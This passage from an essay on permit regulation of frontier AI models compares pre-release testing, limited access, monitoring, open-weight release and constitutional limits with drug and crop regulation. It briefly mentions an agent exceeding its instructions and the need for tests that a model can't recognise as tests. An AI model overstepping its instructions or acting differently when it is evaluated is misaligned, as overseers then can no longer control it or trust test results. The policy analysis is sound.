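A regulator could add a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, only 9 dangerous models get through, or about 1 in 82 of those approved. If the 30 dangerous models that passed the first test also pass the second, the second test catches none of them and blocks another 81 safe models. Combining different kinds of test is therefore better than repeating one kind. The second test might examine the model's internal workings instead of its answers, although researchers don't yet know how much such methods reveal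 about the largest models.

The harder problem is that nobody knows the real error rates. Drug regulators often approve a medicine based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour growth that stands in for survival. Researchers can check a surrogate against deaths in earlier trials. An AI evaluator might measure how much a model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task to estimate how much it would help them make a weapon. There have been no AI-assisted pandemics, so the evaluator has no outcomes to check this surrogate against.

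Evaluators could calibrate their tests on smaller harms, such as fraud and minor cyberattacks, which happen often enough to be counted. But a test that predicts fraud well might not reliably predict a pandemic.

### Limited access

If the model passes, the regulator could let a few thousand vetted customers use it for several months, much as in a clinical trial, before deciding whether to permit full release. Guerreiro and colleagues' analysis supports this kind of two-stage decision when developers may be too optimistic.

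Vetted customers are a poor sample of the people a regulator worries about. A bank that uses the model to check its software won't discover how much the model could help a criminal. The developer could therefore reserve some of the early access for people paid to attack the model, who would try to get past its safeguards over weeks instead of days.

The other customers would still reveal accidents, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. They could also use the time to protect themselves. If the model finds flaws in widely used software, the companies that maintain that software could fix many of them before anyone else gets access.

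This step can't reveal much about very rare disasters, but it can catch ordinary failures before they reach millions of people.

### The decision

The regulator then approves the model, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. *Certified Safe* would give this decision to a board of the regulator's own officials and independent experts in machine learning. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can't release the model. This is the most important difference from current law, which allows release in that case.

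Companies have reason to try to influence a regulator with this much power. *Certified Safe* presents the FAA as a success because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the time the paper was written. Since then, a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The count also excluded two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people on Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. The FAA had certified the MAX after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing's employees. AI regulators would be tempted to do the same, because most of the expertise is inside the companies.

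The Ada Lovelace Institute would fund the regulator through mandatory industry fees and build up a group of independent academic and government experts. It notes that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140m, roughly Anthropic's revenue for a day. The industry can therefore afford the fees, but fees alone don't make a regulator independent, as the FDA's approval of aducanumab suggests.

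The relationship with the regulator can also improve companies' behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so a profitable company will soon need the regulator's approval again and has good reason to be honest. This is at least as true of AI developers, whose models become outdated within months.

As with engineered crops, a permit would probably favour large firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements and practical support for smaller companies with fewer users. A computing threshold would also exempt most small developers. Training a frontier model already costs so much that a permit may not exclude many more developers.

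Industry concentration also makes permits easier to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation may depend partly on an industry having few firms, because the regulator can then keep track of them all. Strict approval for each model may therefore be incompatible with having many competitors at the frontier.

### Updates and monitoring

A drug stays the same molecule for decades, but AI developers change their models often. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and was selling Fable 5.2 by December. Between versions, a developer may adjust the model's instructions or filters every week. If the regulator took 30 days to review each weekly update, it would always have about four applications open for the same model.

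The FDA already regulates medical device software that changes after approval. Since 2022, American law has let the agency approve a plan for future changes together with the device, and the manufacturer may then make those changes without applying again. An AI permit could likewise let a developer fix errors and strengthen filters freely, but require a new application if the developer retrained the model or gave it new tools, or if the model's scores on dangerous tasks rose sharply.

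It would be hard to define what a permit covers. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning a model or connecting it to other software can change its risks, and the company that does this may not be the developer. A model can also become more capable without being changed. *Certified Safe* mentions chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason in steps), which had this effect on existing models as soon as people learned of it. The regulator should therefore retest approved models from time to time, even if the developer reports no changes.

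Companies may also neglect what they promised to do after approval. Drug companies owed the FDA 85 further studies of medicines approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite. An approval that expires unless the developer files its monitoring results, like the EU's consent for engineered crops, would make such promises harder to ignore.

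Monitoring should in some ways be easier for AI than for drugs, because a developer that hosts its model can record how people use it, while a drug company rarely sees patients take its pills. Privacy limits which records the developer can keep, and the regulator still needs the right to see them. *Certified Safe* also warns that a company might deploy a different model from the approved one, or switch off a required safeguard. It recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers because employees would probably be the first to notice.

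### Withdrawal and open weights

If a serious danger appears, the regulator can order the developer to shut off a hosted model within hours. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also require hosting platforms to suspend harmful models, but neither order would recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

The developer in the example should therefore need a separate permit, with a stricter test, to publish the weights. Evaluators would have to remove every safeguard, as a malicious user could after publication, and measure what the model can then do. The regulator would approve publication only if the model without safeguards added little to what people could already do.

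Many useful models would pass such a test, and the rule would not apply to small models if it used the same computing threshold as the rest of the system. But it would block some models that researchers and small companies badly want, including many that nobody would have misused. I think this is justified for models with serious biological or cyber abilities, because a regulator can later approve a model it wrongly blocked but can't undo a release it wrongly allowed.

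### Countries that don't follow

A permit requirement can cover foreign companies that sell in the country, as the EU's rules on organisms do, but it can't stop a company abroad from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters much more for AI than for medicines, whose side effects are mostly limited to the people who take them.

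Opponents of regulation go further, arguing that a country that makes its developers wait will lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. They most often have China in mind. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that no such lead lasts. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that an advantage that disappears that quickly isn't worth giving up safety for.

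This reply is only partly convincing. It weakens the claim that a short delay would make a country lose its lead permanently. But if rivals are so close, a delay of a few months might also put them ahead, and foreign models with the same dangerous abilities would arrive soon regardless of the permit. The permit would then mostly delay the danger. A few months would help against cyberattacks, because companies can repair their software in that time. It would help less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

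The history of drug regulation gives some reason to hope that strict standards can survive international competition. European countries long had weaker drug approval than the United States, but they moved towards the American model rather than pulling American standards down. Carpenter and Ezell say many observers now consider Europe's system the stricter of the two. Drug companies wanted access to both markets, as most AI developers do. But the change took decades, and countries did not fear that better drugs would give a rival a military advantage, as they might with AI.

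### Whether the US Constitution allows it

In the United States, a developer denied a permit could argue that the permit requirement violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher examine how such a challenge might go, but their conclusions are all predictions because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. Courts sided with him, largely because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning probably protects the algorithms developers write to train a model, but probably not the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that instruct a machine and that no human can read as an argument. The model's output is more likely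 to be protected, as the user's speech.

If some of what a release permit covers is speech, requiring the permit is a "prior restraint", meaning that the speaker needs permission first. Courts are very suspicious of outright bans on publication. They are more tolerant of licensing schemes that set clear standards, produce prompt decisions, allow appeals to a court, and require the government to justify a refusal.

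The last of these conflicts with the FDA's approach, which puts the burden of proof on the company. A statute might reconcile the two by listing exactly which evidence a developer must file, so that the government could justify a refusal by showing what was missing. It is unclear whether a court would accept this. A court might not require these safeguards at all if it decided that the permit regulated what models do rather than the ideas they express.

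That distinction also affects how strong the government's reasons must be. A rule that ignores the content of speech must serve an important public interest, and courts have accepted highway safety as one. A rule against particular content, such as instructions for a bioweapon, needs a compelling interest and must restrict little more than necessary. Mark and Scher think such a rule could still survive. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. In 2025 Mark and Scher worried that judges might find the dangers of AI too speculative. The attack on Hugging Face should weaken that objection, at least for cyberattacks.

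Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, so the paper may somewhat overstate what courts would allow. But it treats slow rulemaking as a bigger obstacle to permits than free speech. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed federal rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. These steps alone can take eight months, longer than the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Congress could exempt the agency from some of them, and would probably need to.

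### What carries over from biotechnology

The legal parts of a permit system carry over easily from biotechnology to frontier AI. A government could require developers to file evidence before release, let inspectors check it, place the burden of proof on the company as far as the courts allow, attach conditions and charge fees. None of this requires new science. Withdrawal works even better for a hosted model than for a drug or a crop. A regulator could start with these parts alone and would learn more about each model than it can from a published safety framework.

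The standard of proof can't yet be applied to frontier AI. Regulators would first need tests that a model can't recognise as tests, known error rates for those tests, validated surrogate endpoints, and a reliable way to tell when an update has created a new model. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for AI. Until those indicators exist, a regulator can refuse a model that fails a test, but can't truthfully certify that a passing model's residual risk is below 0.02%.

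Regulators needn't wait. American drug regulation began in 1906 with a law that let officials remove bad products only once they were on sale. Approval before sale came decades later, and the science of clinical trials developed alongside it. Carpenter and Ezell expect AI regulators to learn in a similar way from lighter rules, such as incident reporting. But they acknowledge that the worst disasters may leave nobody able to learn from them.

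Some parts of drug approval will probably never carry over to frontier AI. A general model has no single disease to treat, so there is no natural measure of its benefit. Trials measure harm by counting cases, which doesn't work for catastrophes that should never happen even once. Even with better tests, a company can't recall a model's weights after releasing them openly.

### Narrower permits

Some permits would need much less measurement. Existing agencies could approve particular uses, as the FDA already does for AI in medical devices. Approving uses suits the dangers that Wang and colleagues have in mind, because an agency can measure how well a program reads X-rays, but it does little about catastrophic misuse.

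A government could also require permits only for customers who want a model's most dangerous abilities. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, proposes that laboratories show a biosafety certificate or give similar assurances before using a model with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities. The proposal is mainly meant to prevent accidents. GovAI expects AI to bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and workers in poorly funded laboratories who mean no harm but have never had biosafety training.

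Under this proposal, an inspector would check whether the laboratory had suitable rooms, trained staff and a plan for accidents. Biosafety specialists have known how to do this for decades, and the regulator wouldn't have to work out everything the model might do. Someone would still have to decide which models were dangerous enough to need the rule, but a mistake would do less harm. If the threshold was too low, some laboratories would fill in unnecessary forms, but everyone else could keep using the model for other work.

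The proposal would also cover some of the companies that biotechnology rules do not. For example, the investor-funded start-up that wanted to make an animal virus more transmissible would need the certificate before it could use a powerful model to help design the experiment.

The requirement would not affect a laboratory that did without AI or used a model with open weights. A developer could also win customers from a more careful rival by asking for weaker assurances, much as some DNA suppliers skip screening, so the requirement would have to bind every developer that sells such access. Even a laboratory certified to work safely could employ someone who intends harm. GovAI therefore describes biosafety as the foundation for other defences, not a replacement for them.
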